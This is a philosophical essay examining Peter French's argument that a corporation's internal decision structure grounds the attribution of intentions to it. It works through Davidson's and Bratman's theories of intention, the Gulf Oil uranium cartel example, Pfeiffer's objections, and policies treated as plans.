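# Corporate internal decision structures as grounds for attributing intentions to organizations

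## What it means to say that an organization intends something

People often attribute intentions to organizations. A newspaper reports that a company intended to mislead its customers, or a union complains that management means to close a plant. Philosophers and lawyers have long disagreed over what, if anything, makes such statements true. In "The Corporation as a Moral Person" (1979), the American philosopher Peter French argued that a company can have intentions of its own because it has a corporate internal decision structure, meaning an organization chart together with the rules by which the organization recognizes a decision as its own. Later writers still defend and attack his argument. The same question about intentions now arises for groups of AI agents that work under assigned roles and fixed rules.

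The sentence "the company intended to mislead its customers" can be read in three ways. On a literal reading, it is true or false of the company itself. French read such sentences this way, and so does the philosopher Christian List. According to Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, List counts firms, courts and states as agents because social scientists could not otherwise make sense of what they do. On a second reading, "the company" is shorthand for certain people, such as the sales director and two colleagues who approved a brochure. The philosopher H. D. Lewis took this view shortly after the Second World War, when he argued that only individuals act and answer for their actions. On a third reading, the sentence is useful as-if talk. A speaker ascribes an intention by analogy with human beings, or a legislature decrees that courts shall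 treat a firm as though it had a mind, but neither supposes that the firm has mental states. The philosopher Manuel Velasquez later turned this reading into an objection to French.

The same claim about a company's intention can be true on one reading and false on another. Suppose six managers each approve one part of an advertisement that is deceptive as a whole, though none of them meant to deceive anybody. On the shorthand reading, it is false that the company intended to deceive, because there is no person whose intention the claim could be shorthand for. On a literal reading, the claim might still be true, if something about the company itself amounts to an aim of deceiving. If instead a single salesman lies to customers against the company's rules, somebody at the company intended to mislead them, but it is much less clear that the company did.

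### Acting for a reason

Choosing between the readings requires an account of what intending is. French took his from the American philosopher Donald Davidson. In *Essays on Actions and Events*, a collection of papers going back to 1963, Davidson (2001) starts from the reasons people give for what they do. Someone who acts for a reason has a "pro attitude" (such as a desire, a sense of duty or a passing urge) toward actions of a certain kind, and believes that the action in question is of that kind. Davidson calls this pair a primary reason. For example, a man's primary reason for flipping a switch might be that he wants to light up the room and believes that flipping the switch will light it up.

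The man's desire and belief must also have caused him to flip the switch. A person can have a reason for doing something, and do it, but for a different reason. Davidson argues that "because" in "he did it because he wanted light" marks a causal connection, and that without one we cannot distinguish the reason he acted on from the other reasons he had. But causation is not enough. Ferrero, in *Intention*, a survey of Davidson's views on the subject, retells the case of a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of the man on his rope and knows that he could do so by loosening his grip. The thought so unnerves him that his hands slip. His desire and belief caused the movement, but he did not let go intentionally. The reason has to cause the action in the right way, and Davidson despaired of spelling out what the right way is.

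Both points carry over to organizations. If a company has a policy of raising prices on old products and a clerk raises one of those prices through a typing error, the increase fits the policy, but the policy does not explain it. Or a board might resolve to mislead customers about a recall, and a secretary might be so shaken by the resolution that she posts the wrong letter, which happens to mislead them. The resolution would then have caused the deception, but only in the way that the climber's desire caused his hands to slip.

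The other half of the account concerns how actions are described. When the man flips the switch, he also unknowingly alerts a prowler that he is at home. Davidson insists that the man does one thing, which has several true descriptions. It is intentional when described as flipping the switch but unintentional when described as alerting the prowler.

An action is intentional only under some description of it, a point French illustrated with one of Davidson's examples. In his mother's room, Hamlet hears someone behind the arras (a wall hanging) and runs his sword through it, killing Polonius, the king's counsellor. Hamlet intentionally kills the person behind the arras but does not intentionally kill Polonius, even though they are the same person and there is only one killing. Philosophers call talk of intention opaque because replacing one name with another for the same thing can make a true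 sentence false. For this reason, Davidson thinks it is a mistake to sort actions into the intentional and the unintentional, since the stabbing of Polonius would belong in both groups.

A person can do something without intending to do it. In Davidson's view, a person is the agent of an event if he did it intentionally under at least one description. If I tip out my cup on purpose, believing it holds tea when it holds coffee, then spilling the coffee is my action, although I did not intend to spill coffee. If the coffee spills because you jog my elbow, spilling it is not my action. The same distinctions apply when customers complain about a false interest rate in a company's leaflet. The company may have printed the rate to deceive them. It may have believed the rate was correct, in which case it misled them without intending to. Or an outside printer may have altered the figure, in which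 case the company did not mislead anyone.

Foreseen side effects fall between what an agent intends and what she does unknowingly. Ferrero imagines an electrician who flips a switch only to test the circuit, foreseeing that the bulb will light up the room but not caring whether it does. On Davidson's account, it is unclear whether she lights up the room unintentionally in the same way that she alerts a prowler she knows nothing about. A bank that shrinks its small print to save paper, knowing that many customers will misread their contracts, is in much the same position, and accusations that a company "intended" some harm are often about conduct of this kind. Some disputes over corporate intention may therefore be disputes over foreseen side effects, and the same disputes would arise if the bank were one person.

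French relies on redescription, which means describing one event in a second true way. When three executives vote, the same event may also be a company's decision. But a second description does not by itself introduce a second agent. Flipping the switch and alerting the prowler, for example, are two descriptions of what one man did. French therefore needs grounds for holding that the new description gives the company's reasons and not just a fuller account of the executives' reasons. The decision structure is meant to provide them.

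Axeman (1990), in *The Duo-Dimensionality of Corporate Responsibility*, a dissertation largely about French, objects that French has no right to this account of intention, because Davidson nowhere suggests that anything but a human being could be an intentional agent. The agents in Davidson's examples are people. He also holds that whatever an agent does comes down to primitive actions, which the agent does not do by doing something else, and that these are bodily movements in a broad sense that includes mental acts such as deciding, whereas a company has no body. But the objection is weaker than it seems, because Davidson was writing about people and did not argue that nothing else could qualify. His list of pro attitudes even includes economic prejudices and public goals, so far as one can interpret them as attitudes of an agent. Whether one can do so for a company is what is in dispute.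 Anyone who wants the literal reading has to identify something in the company that functions as the desire and something that functions as the belief, and then show that together they cause what the company does.

Anyone who literally attributes intentions to companies must also account for intentions about the future. In 1963 Davidson thought that the phrase "the intention with which he did it" only redescribes an action in terms of its reason and does not name a state of mind. By 1978 he had changed his mind, because a person can intend to do something next year without having done anything about it yet, which leaves no action to redescribe. Ferrero explains that on Davidson's later view an intention is a state in its own right, an "all-out" judgment in favour of acting. Companies constantly have plans of this sort. For example, a board may have resolved to close a plant next spring but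 not yet told anyone. A literal account must identify what in the company the intention consists of during the months before anything happens.

### Crowds, organizations and reduction

Not every group can plausibly have intentions of its own. French distinguishes aggregates from conglomerates. As Axeman explains the distinction, an aggregate is a collection of people, such as the students at a bus stop, and it becomes a different collection if one of them leaves. A conglomerate, such as General Motors or Yale University, stays the same organization while its members come and go. It has internal procedures for deciding on joint action, and its members occupy roles, some with power over others. Members are held to stricter standards of conduct than outsiders, and they usually join through a definite step such as employment or election. French also notes that some group names refer to neither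 kind, as in "The American people have the highest standard of living in the world," which is really a statement about most Americans.

The line between a crowd and an organization is not always sharp. A mob can acquire leaders and a plan within an hour, and a small firm may be hard to recognize as the same firm after its founder leaves. Surviving a change of members doesn't show much by itself either, since a river stays the same river while all its water changes, and nobody thinks a river has aims. Of the features on French's list, the procedure for reaching decisions seems most relevant to intention. The philosopher Virginia Held, whom Fourie cites, used the same feature to draw the line for moral responsibility, arguing that a collective with a decision procedure can be morally responsible but a random collection of individuals cannot.

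Reduction is the claim that an organization's intentions are just the intentions of particular people. This is very plausible for a crowd. If a mob wanted to burn down a shop, that is because enough of the people in it wanted to, and a man forced along by the others did not share that wish. Reductionists hold that the same is true of General Motors, and that the activities of any group are really the activities of individuals.

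This claim is stronger than the truism that companies act only through people, which French also accepts. The reductionist must also say which people's intentions count. He can't include every employee, since most never heard of the decision, and a majority of the board may be too few if the board approved a summary and the deception was in the details. According to Axeman, French objects that dividing a corporate act among the members can attribute it to people who neither knew of it nor intended it. A careful reductionist can answer that he divides it only among those who did know. Cases like the six managers and the advertisement are harder for him, because nobody had the relevant intention. He must then say that the company had no such intention either, and that the public is mistaken if it thinks otherwise.

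Some philosophers take a position between treating a group as a mere collection of individuals and treating it as a corporate agent. Fourie mentions John Searle, who holds that intentions of the form "we intend" do not reduce to individual intentions plus mutual beliefs, and Michael Bratman, who explains shared agency through individuals' interlocking plans, without a group mind. Margaret Gilbert goes further and argues that people who commit themselves jointly form a plural subject, distinct from each of them. These accounts seem to fit two friends moving a piano better than a multinational company, where most employees have formed no plan with the board. French's approach has an advantage here because it relies on the organization's rules, which can connect people who share no plan.

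### The company in law

Lawyers argued about the nature of the corporation long before French did, and *Corporate Personality* (2016) describes the theoretical battles of the nineteenth century as fierce. French reviews three theories. According to the fiction theory, which is rooted in Roman law, a corporation is a person only because lawyers pretend that it is one. The aggregate theory treats the corporate name as a convenient label for the members, who hold the actual rights and duties. According to the reality theory, organizations exist as social facts before any statute mentions them, and lawmakers merely acknowledge them. Gindis (2009) finds two disputes in this history, one between fiction and reality and the other between aggregate and entity. Both disputes continue. *Real Entity Theory Without Metaphysics* (2025) replies to two company lawyers, Stephen Bainbridge and Susan Watson.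 Bainbridge objects that corporations do not themselves act but need human beings to take and carry out decisions. Watson grants that organizations may have a "sociological personality" but holds that a company comes into existence only through incorporation. French thinks that the law alone cannot settle what a corporation is, because a legal person is simply a holder of legal rights and duties, and lawmakers can give that status to things without intentions. Fourie points out that a newborn child is already a legal person, though it cannot make a contract. A ruling that a company is a legal person therefore does not settle whether the company has wants or beliefs.

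### Intending, moral agency and blame

Much of the literature treats three questions as one: whether an organization can intend something, whether it can be a moral agent, and whether anyone can rightly blame it. French is partly responsible, since in 1979 he moved directly from intention to morality. On Axeman's reading, French held that any intentional agent is thereby a moral person, so showing that companies have intentions was enough to admit them to the moral community as full members. That step is doubtful, because a cat stalking a bird is plainly trying to catch it, yet nobody holds the cat to moral standards. One could therefore accept French's account of corporate intentions and still deny that a corporation is a moral agent.

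Strudler (2023), in *The Contours of Corporate Moral Agency*, argues that even if group moral agents exist, it makes little sense to count the corporation itself among them. He concludes that the state should not prosecute corporations for crimes.

A judgment against a company, or public anger at it, is weak evidence that the company intended anything, because blame does not imply intention. In *Corporate Moral Agency*, French distinguishes blame that identifies who or what did something from blame that holds someone accountable for it. In the first sense, one can blame cold weather, which has no intentions, for a garage door that will not open. Accountability means being liable to answer to somebody, and it depends on an existing relationship such as a contract, a promise or an appointment. It does not require intention either, since a driver who carelessly runs someone over is answerable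 for something he never meant to do. Axeman concludes that a corporation intends nothing but is still legally responsible for its acts, while moral responsibility falls on the people who made the decisions.

The subject here is whether an organization can intend something. Moral agency and blame are relevant only where an argument about intention depends on them.

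## French's argument from the decision structure

French did not write out his argument in numbered steps, and in the 1979 paper it runs together with the claim that companies are moral persons. Separated from that claim and put as strongly as possible, the argument about intention is this:

1. An agent does something intentionally if it acts for a reason of its own, meaning a desire (or other pro attitude) and a belief that together cause the action in the right way.
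2. One event can have several true descriptions, and rules can make a description true that would be false without them.
3. Under a company's procedural rules, certain acts by people in certain positions are also decisions of the company.
4. A company has established policies, which contain aims and beliefs that need not be those of anyone who works there.
5. When people follow the procedure and the resulting decision carries out one of these policies, the policy explains why the company made the decision, whatever private reasons the people had.
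6. Companies make some decisions that meet both conditions.

Therefore, companies do some things intentionally, for reasons of their own.

Premise 1 is Davidson's account of acting for a reason, with "agent" in place of "person". Most of the difficulty is in premise 5, which is more demanding as stated above than in French's own version. He required only that the decision be consistent with company policy, an instance of it, or a way of implementing it. But an act can be consistent with a policy without happening because of it, as when the price went up because of a clerk's typing error.

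### The chart and the recognition rules

The first part of a decision structure is the organization chart, which shows the positions in the company and how they relate to one another. The treasurer, for example, has a certain relationship to the director of internal audit, whoever holds the two positions. French calls the chart the grammar of corporate decision-making. He does not develop the comparison very far, but the idea seems to be that the chart determines whose acts can combine into a decision, whatever is decided, just as grammar determines which words can combine into a sentence, whatever the sentence is about.

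The second part is the set of recognition rules, which French calls the logic of corporate decisions. These rules determine whether a decision or act counts as the organization's. French adapted the idea from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. Axeman points out, however, that Hart was writing about what makes rules and decisions legitimate and did not connect recognition rules with intention.

French has two kinds of recognition rule. The procedural test is whether people made the decision in the authorized way. The chart shows part of this, since a group at one level typically reaches a decision and a higher level ratifies it, sometimes all the way up to the board. The policy test is whether the decision carries out the company's policy, which French also calls the company's image of itself, as distinct from its public image. In *Corporate Moral Agency*, he describes this policy as the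 "basic belief of the corporation", a phrase he borrowed from a businessman, G. C. Buzby of the Chilton Company. To identify a company's policy, French would look at its certificate of incorporation, its annual reports and the precedents set by its earlier actions.

French compares a corporation's decision structure to the rules of a game. Anyone can slide a carved piece of wood across a squared board, but nobody can castle or give checkmate without the rules of chess. The rules make new descriptions of the movement true. In *Corporate Moral Agency*, the kinds of chess piece correspond to the structure's grammar, the permitted moves correspond to its logic, and the game is more than the movement of any one piece. Similarly, three people raising their hands in a room can be a company's decision only because rules make it count as one.

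The comparison supports premises 2 and 3 well but premise 5 only weakly. A beginner who moves his queen without looking may give checkmate by accident. The rules make that move a win, but they don't make it true that he intended to win with it. No one thinks that chess itself has intentions either, however many new descriptions its rules make possible. For rules to give a company intentions as well as decisions, they must do something that the rules of chess do not.

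### The vote on the uranium cartel

French's main example is Gulf Oil, an American company that became involved in a uranium cartel in the 1970s. He imagines three executives, X, Y and Z, who have to decide whether Gulf will join. They have a large stack of papers from more junior staff, including factual reports, contingency plans, legal opinions, financial forecasts and statements of departments' views.

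Some of the people who wrote these papers may have had personal reasons for what they wrote. A geologist, for example, may have praised the uranium business because he hoped to run part of it. But his colleagues have revised his draft, and his department has fitted it into its own paper. French says that this process dilutes personal reasons, because the group's contribution replaces each person's before anything reaches the three executives. This is a claim about how offices work, and it may often be false. A determined department head can push a private scheme through several rounds of review, and review can strengthen a bias the group shares. The argument doesn't depend on dilution, however. If a policy really explains the decision, it doesn't matter that some private motives survived the review.

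X, Y and Z then all vote in favour. Voting is Gulf's authorized procedure for questions of this kind, so their vote passes the procedural test, and the same event is also Gulf's deciding to join the cartel.

At the first stage, French claims only that the vote was Gulf's decision, which leaves open why Gulf made it. Suppose the executives mixed up the numbers of two resolutions and adopted the one they meant to reject. The vote would still be valid and would bind Gulf until they voted again, but it would be odd to say that Gulf had adopted that resolution on purpose. French does not discuss a further difficulty. For Davidson, an event is an agent's action only if it is intentional under some description. An event that passes only the procedural test is therefore a corporate act in the weaker sense that the rules credit it to Gulf, but it is not yet Gulf's action in Davidson's sense.

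French intends the policy test to supply the missing reason. Gulf has an established policy of increasing its profits, and joining the cartel would reduce competition, leading to higher profits and better dividends for shareholders. The policy takes the place of the desire in Davidson's account, and the view that the cartel would reduce competition takes the place of the belief. French says less about the belief, but the reports are its obvious source, since he holds that the structure's main function is to draw experience from different levels of the company into its decisions. Given both the policy and the belief, he thinks one can properly say that Gulf joined the cartel intentionally.

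He adds that the executives' private reasons make no difference to this. If X voted in favour only because he had taken a bribe, he is to blame for taking it, but Gulf, not X, joined the cartel, and Gulf's reason was to limit competition. French says the same would hold if one of the three had no reason for voting as he did.

A decision can also pass the procedural test but fail the policy test. If the three executives followed the correct procedure in voting to hand Gulf's best mine to a rival that they secretly owned, the transfer would be a corporate act but would serve no policy of Gulf's. French would not call it intentional on Gulf's part, and that seems right. But a company might have a firm policy against price-fixing, and its board might still vote, after months of careful planning, to fix prices. Most people would say that this company fixed prices intentionally and broke its own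 policy. French can say so only if he finds another policy that the decision served, such as the pursuit of profit, and explains why that one counts.

In the real case, Gulf took part in the cartel through a Canadian subsidiary, Gulf Minerals Canada, which was developing a uranium deposit at Rabbit Lake in Saskatchewan. Applying French's tests to this case would require knowing whether the relevant decision structure was the subsidiary's or the parent company's. *The Uranium Club* (2024), a history of the cartel, argues that the location of Gulf's uranium mines was one of the main influences on its role in the cartel. This is the sort of explanation French has in mind, because it explains what the company did without going into executives' private motives. But a mine's location is not itself a reason to act, so it bears on Gulf's intentions only if a belief about what a cartel could do for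 mines there played a part in the decision.

### One event, two acts

French says that X's voting and Gulf's deciding are "causally inseparable". Neither causes the other, but if either causes some later event, such as a rise in the price of uranium, then so does the other. The decision structure connects them in this way.

French also says that the two acts may have different properties and that they have different causal ancestors, the chains of earlier events that led to them. X's vote was corrupt and took a second or two. Gulf's decision was unanimous, which no single vote can be, and it committed the company for years. The bribe led to X's vote, whereas Gulf's policy and the staff reports led to Gulf's decision.

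All of this is hard to reconcile with the idea that there is only one event. If X's voting and Gulf's deciding are the same event, whatever is true of one is true of the other, including what caused it. Davidson accepts this consequence. He holds that an event's causes do not depend on how it is described, although whether it was intentional does. So if a bribe helped to cause X's voting, it also helped to cause Gulf's deciding. French could say instead that there are two events, but then he could no longer argue, as Davidson does about the man at the light switch, that a single event has two true descriptions.

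One solution is to identify Gulf's decision with X, Y and Z voting together, and to treat X's vote as only part of that event. A part can have properties and causes that the whole lacks, just as one wall of a house can be crooked when the house as a whole is not. This solves the puzzle about unanimity, but the bribe remains in the history of Gulf's decision, because that history includes whatever caused a necessary part of the decision.

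French would do better to talk about explanations than about causes. An event has the same causes under every description, but a fact that explains it under one description may not explain it under another. The bribe explains why X voted in favour. Whether it also explains why Gulf joined depends on the rest of the case. Suppose the rules required all three votes, the reports were evenly balanced, and X would have voted against joining if nobody had paid him. Then Gulf is in the cartel because of a bribe, and it is misleading to say that it joined to limit competition. If the reports all favoured joining and any honest person in X's job would have voted the same way, the bribe made no difference to what Gulf did, and French's description is the better one. French drew no such distinction. He thought X's bribe left the corporate reason unaffected in any case, and that claim is too strong.

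### From a new description to a reason

Axeman accepts much of what French says about how companies decide, but she objects when he redescribes corporate acts as acts that the corporation itself intends. She calls this a "metaphysical leap". In her view, the corporation acts only metaphorically.

There is a gap here, because rules can create some things but not others. Debts, goals in football and company decisions exist because people follow rules under which they exist, and a goal is no less real for being a ball crossing a line. But suppose a club has a rule that whatever the secretary writes in the minutes counts as the club's wish. Members could then correctly say "the club wishes to repaint the hall", but this would not show that anyone or anything wanted the hall repainted, except perhaps the secretary. If French's policy test were only another rule about what people may say, it would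 yield only as-if intentions.

French's test helps explain a company's decision only if the company's policy affected that decision. If Gulf had had a policy of staying out of the nuclear business, its staff would probably have written different reports, or none, and the three executives would probably have turned the cartel down even if each of them privately liked the idea. If so, Gulf's actual policy helped bring about the decision to join, and "Gulf joined to increase its profits" helps explain it. If the executives would have joined anyway and found a policy to cite afterwards, that description doesn't explain the decision, even though the decision was consistent with policy and they followed the procedure exactly.

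This is also why consistency with policy is too weak a condition. French allows any reason that fits the company's basic policy to serve as the company's reason, and his example is increasing profits. Almost any business decision can fit that policy. Joining the cartel might raise profits by keeping prices up, and staying out might protect them by avoiding lawsuits. A policy that fits both choices equally well does not by itself explain why Gulf chose one over the other. The explanation has to include more specific beliefs, such as a finance department's view that the gains would outweigh the legal risk, and evidence that the decision depended on them.

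French's account has one advantage over Davidson's. Davidson could not say what it is for a reason to cause an action in the right way, and the question remains open for people. French's account can answer it for companies, because a company's rules spell out a route from reasons to action, in which staff report, executives vote, a higher level ratifies and somebody carries out the instruction. If a secretary is so shaken by a resolution that she posts the wrong letter, the resolution caused her action, but not by this route. French did not make this point himself, and it holds only so far as the company actually decides things the way its rules lay down.

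A reductionist will reply that policies affect decisions only because employees know about them and apply them, so the causes are the employees' beliefs. French can accept this and still deny that the aim that explains the decision has to be one of the employees' own aims. X wants his money, Y wants to keep the peace, and Z always does what the lawyers recommend. All three know that proposals at Gulf are accepted or rejected according to their effect on profit, and this proposal reached them because it was expected to limit competition. Limiting competition might then be the aim that best explains the decision, even if none of the three wants it.

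This is the best case for the literal reading, stronger than the appeal to redescription, but it does not quite settle the matter. A reductionist can accept everything in the story and still say that an aim nobody holds is only a pattern in how people follow rules. Gulf had a desire if a desire is whatever steers an agent's decisions in this way, but the 1979 argument would not force someone who thinks a desire must be a state of a single mind to agree.

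### Pfeiffer's objection

A different criticism concerns which groups have a decision structure. French distinguishes conglomerates from aggregates by whether a group remains the same group when its members change, and he holds that only conglomerates have decision procedures and defined roles. Pfeiffer, in *The Central Distinction in the Theory of Corporate Moral Personhood* (1990), argues that the difference is at best one of degree, and that drawing the line in a particular case requires a judgement about one's purposes.

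Pfeiffer illustrates the point about degree with one of French's own examples of an aggregate, the neighbours who were said to have watched passively while a man murdered Kitty Genovese in New York. He suggests that even they may have had a rudimentary decision procedure. He speculates that a woman on the second floor might have seen that a man on the third was calm and taken this as a cue to do nothing, that the apartment manager had power over everybody's lease, and that a lawyer in the building might once have called a meeting about the landlord. These possibilities don't much weaken French's argument, because taking a cue from a neighbour affects what each person does, but no rule among the neighbours made anything count as the group's decision. A gang with a recognized leader and settled habits would be a better example, and there French probably should admit that the difference is one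 of degree.

In his second argument, which is about companies, Pfeiffer imagines people who retired from Gulf ten years ago and say that it isn't the same company. If a court convicts Gulf of a crime that began after they left, they may insist that so many new people have made it a different company. If Gulf does something admirable, they may say that it is still the company they built. French can't answer that Gulf's policies and procedures have stayed the same, because he would then be using those to identify the company and would have abandoned his test about members. He can't appeal to the name "Gulf Oil" either, since the question is whether the name still refers to the same thing. Pfeiffer concludes that whether a company is a conglomerate depends partly on the purposes for which one asks, such as taxation, debt or reputation.

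He also describes a company in anarchy, with its procedures in disarray and its staff ignoring every policy. It would still be a corporation, and perhaps a conglomerate, but it would have no working decision structure. Being a conglomerate is therefore different from having a decision structure.

Pfeiffer considers the reply that the distinction is useful even if it is imprecise, because companies survive mass layoffs but mobs do not survive losing their members. He responds that his complaint extends beyond a few borderline cases, since there may be no clear cases on either side if the answer changes with the purposes of the person who asks.

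French would do better to give up the test about members. None of the six premises mentions aggregates or conglomerates. They require only that a group have procedures for making decisions and policies that explain some of those decisions, and one can look for these directly. The company in a state of anarchy is then no longer a problem, because French should say that it intends nothing until somebody restores order. The retirees are less of a problem too, because people who say that a friend back from a war is not the same man do not conclude that he no longer owes them money.

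Pfeiffer leaves room for this reply. He allows that companies may be moral persons and that French's features might serve as criteria, though they would then establish only degrees of moral personhood. It seems no problem for intention to come in degrees, since small children also come to have intentions gradually. Someone must still judge how much structure is enough, and Pfeiffer suggests that the line may be best drawn according to one's purposes in blaming or punishing, so people with different purposes may draw it differently. In a later book he defended blaming organizations, partly on practical grounds. According to a review in Philosophy Now, *Why Blame the Organization by Raymond Pfeiffer*, one benefit is that when nobody can identify the individuals at fault, there is still a legal entity to punish and to pay damages. This is a reason to blame a company whether or not it intended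 anything.

### The 1984 book

Five years after the paper, French made its argument part of a much broader account in *Collective and Corporate Responsibility* (1984). The paper's title, "The Corporation as a Moral Person", became the title of the third chapter, which comes after two chapters on kinds of groups and before one on decision structures. Pfeiffer objects mostly to the two new opening chapters, which made sorting groups look like the foundation of the argument.

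French's account of the decision structure changed little between the paper and the book. Axeman reports that the book lists three elements (the organizational chart, the procedural rules and the policies) where the paper had two, but the difference comes only from counting the two kinds of recognition rule separately. In Pfeiffer's summary, the structure also includes customs, so not all of it has to be written down. French kept the step from redescription to intention, and Axeman calls the book's version of that step a leap.

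More of the new material is about what follows once a company counts as an agent, with chapters on the McDonnell-Douglas DC-10 airliner, the crash of an Air New Zealand flight on Mount Erebus in Antarctica and the punishment of criminal corporations. In the Erebus chapter French proposes a principle of responsive adjustment. A company that unintentionally causes a disaster, and then fails to change the practices that led to it, can be answerable for the original disaster as well as for its failure to change. The principle covers what a company does over time, whereas the Gulf example involved a single vote. In the 1990s French also stopped comparing a corporate policy to a desire paired with a belief and began treating corporate policies as plans.

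## Standing policies as an organization's general intentions

In "Integrity, Intentions, and Corporations" (1996), French began to treat corporate policies as plans. He was adopting Michael Bratman's planning theory, which treats an individual's intentions as parts of plans. A company clearly has plans, and many of them are standing policies, which are general commitments to act in a certain way whenever a certain kind of situation arises.

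### Intentions as plans

In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman starts with intentions about the future, such as his own intention to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday. He gives two reasons why people form such intentions, though they could in principle decide each thing as it came up. Deliberation takes time, so it helps to do some of it in advance. People also need to coordinate what they do on different days, and to coordinate with each other.

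Once he has decided to fly on Sunday, he treats the question as settled. His plan is only partial, because he still has to work out how to get to the airport. If he made no arrangements, his plans could be criticized as incoherent. His plans also rule out some options. He has already planned to meet an old friend that afternoon, so he can't take an afternoon limousine. That leaves a taxi and a bus, and he chooses between them by weighing speed and convenience against cost. When the time comes, his intention guides what he does, so if he misses the first taxi, he looks for another.

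Bratman argued in *Two Faces of Intention* (1984) that intentions, unlike desires, should be possible to carry out together if one's beliefs are true. He can rationally want both to play basketball and to finish a paper today, knowing that he can't do both, but it would be irrational to intend both. People also sometimes settle on one of two options that attract them equally, and then their desires and beliefs do not explain the choice. Bratman concludes that an intention is a distinct state of mind and not a combination of desires and beliefs.

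People also tend not to reconsider their intentions, though they can. In one of Bratman's examples, someone has chosen the theatre over a piano concert and finds on arrival that the tickets cost more than he expected. He might switch if he reconsidered, but that would take time and could upset other plans that depend on his decision. It can therefore be reasonable to keep an intention that one would have dropped on reflection. People mostly decide whether to reconsider out of habit, and Bratman judges such habits by how well they serve a person's desires in the long run.

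For Bratman, a policy is a general intention, one that covers a kind of occasion rather than a single occasion. A driver may intend to wear a seat belt on tonight's trip, or whenever she drives. If she has the general intention, she doesn't need to weigh the merits of seat belts each time she gets into the car.

### What French gains

Bratman's planning theory helps French account for a board that has resolved to close a plant next spring but told no one. On this theory, the resolution can already be an intention if it shapes what the company does in the meantime, for example by leading it to turn down orders for the summer. Plans are also more specific than a wish for profit. A company's sales staff may want more customers while its accountants want fewer bad debts, and a policy settles how the company will act on these conflicting aims.

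Bratman explains intentions by their role in reasoning and action. If something in a company has the same role, French can call it an intention without having to show that the company feels any desire.

French's account still requires beliefs, since a plan must be consistent with what the planner believes. Morrison and Mota, who apply the philosophy of intention to organizations, describe a corporate mind as a set of long-lived beliefs and intentions that drive what the organization does. Bratman's theory of individuals also includes desires, because he holds that plans are worth having when they help people satisfy their rational desires. In *Moore on Intention and Volition*, he suggests that cats may act on desires and beliefs without making plans, but he does not describe any creature that makes plans without desires. According to a review by Roth, Bratman later extended the theory to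 institutions and gave them intentions that are separate from reasons. French went further, holding that companies act for reasons of their own.

The word "plan" is also ambiguous, as Bratman points out in a footnote to the 1984 paper. It can mean an abstract structure, roughly a list of what to do in which circumstances, or the state of having such a plan. Bratman uses it for the state, which he puts in the same category as desires and beliefs. A company's policy manual contains plans in the abstract sense, but French has to show that the company is in the state of having them.

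### A lender's policy

Suppose a lender has a policy of refusing any loan that would push a borrower's debt payments above 40 per cent of monthly income. A woman who earns $4,000 a month and already pays $1,100 on other debts applies for a loan that would cost her another $600 a month. Her payments would total $1,700, or 42.5 per cent of her income, so the loan officer turns it down. Repaying the loan over more years at $450 a month would bring the total to $1,550, or just under 39 per cent. The officer can consider this option, and she weighs the extra interest against the longer risk. The policy has filtered the officer's options, much as the meeting with the friend ruled out the limousine.

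The next applicant rents out beehives to almond growers. None of the lender's managers has ever thought about beekeepers, but the policy still applies to him, and it rules out the loan if his payments would come to 45 per cent of his income. The policy doesn't settle everything, because his income varies and someone has to decide whether to use last year's figure or an average. In Bratman's terms, the plan is partial and the lender has to fill it in.

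Ten years later, everyone who voted for the lender's policy has left. An officer who joined last week applies it to a trainee surgeon whose pay will soon triple. She is a safe borrower, and the lender would probably approve her loan if it reconsidered the policy in her case. But reconsidering it for every promising applicant might cost more than the lost business, so the lender can reasonably refuse her, for the same reason that it can be reasonable to pay for the expensive theatre ticket.

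The policy resembles an intention in that it filters options, covers new cases and survives changes of staff, but these features are not enough to make it one. Suppose the lender goes out of business and a museum displays its lending manual. The rule in the manual still excludes the loan at 42.5 per cent. It still covers the beekeeper, as any general rule covers cases its authors never imagined, and it has outlasted the entire staff. Yet no one would say that the manual intends to refuse anybody. Bratman also defines stability as a planner's resistance to reopening a question, and a manual can outlast its staff without any such resistance.

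Unlike the manual in the museum, the working lender's policy affects what people do, most clearly when something goes wrong. Suppose applicants begin to hide their debts. The collections department notices more defaults, another department buys credit reports, and the lawyers rewrite the application form. The lender is now looking for new means of keeping to its policy, as Bratman looks for a second taxi. It also builds other plans around the policy, such as a budget that assumes few defaults, and reconsiders the policy when something important changes, such as a new law on lending.

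These responses also help show what the lender intends. If officers calculated the ratio from the figures on the form and nobody cared whether those figures were true, it would be doubtful that the lender intended to refuse people with too much debt. At most, it would intend to refuse people whose forms showed too much debt. The number of refusals is a poorer guide to the lender's intention. Bratman notes that someone who intends to do something if a condition holds has carried out that intention if the condition never holds, so a lender with only cautious applicants could have this policy for years without refusing anyone.

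A reductionist can reply that employees do all the noticing, buying and rewriting. This objection is as strong against attributing plans to organizations as it was against attributing desires to them. Bratman's theory of individuals does not answer it, but it gives a better description of what someone has to find in an organization before calling its policy an intention.

### Buzby's remark

In his 1979 paper, French quotes G. C. Buzby, the businessman from whom he took the phrase about a corporation's basic belief. Buzby held that a company's policy is inviolate, and that once somebody violates it, it is no longer the company's policy.

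An organization can still have a policy after one of its members breaches it. If a single breach ended the policy, a lender would cease to have a policy on debt as soon as one officer secretly approved a loan at 45 per cent, and it would have no grounds for disciplining him. People's intentions also survive lapses. A man who intends to stop smoking may still intend to stop after having one cigarette at a wedding, and he shows it by what he does the next morning.

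Buzby may have meant, more sensibly, that a policy managers allow people to ignore isn't really the company's policy. Bratman's theory supports this, because an intention normally controls what one does when the time comes. If the lender approves half of the applications above the limit and no one objects, the limit isn't really its policy. But if it finds the loan at 45 per cent, reprimands the officer and tightens its checks, its response helps show that the policy is in force. Exceptions approved by a credit committee needn't count against the policy either, so long as they stay rare and somebody has to justify them.

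### Wrongdoing that official policy forbids

Few companies have an official policy of breaking the law, and many have one against it. If a company intends only what its official policies support, it can hardly ever intend to do wrong, and it could erase its intention to commit fraud by publishing a code of conduct. Buzby's remark solves only part of this problem for French. If managers violate the policy against fraud, that policy may lapse, but that doesn't give the company a policy in favour of fraud.

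According to Strudler, Volkswagen engineers working under management's direction developed devices that misrepresented the cars' toxic emissions during official tests. This fraud would have been just as deliberate if the company had had a policy of obeying the law.

The planning theory deals with the problem better than the 1979 policy test because it allows for intentions that aren't policies. A board that fixes prices in breach of company policy has a plan to fix them, and so intends to. Its plan is inconsistent with its policy, which is a fault in a planner, but people have such faults too. A man who has resolved to save money can spend weeks planning a holiday he can't afford, and he still intends to take it.

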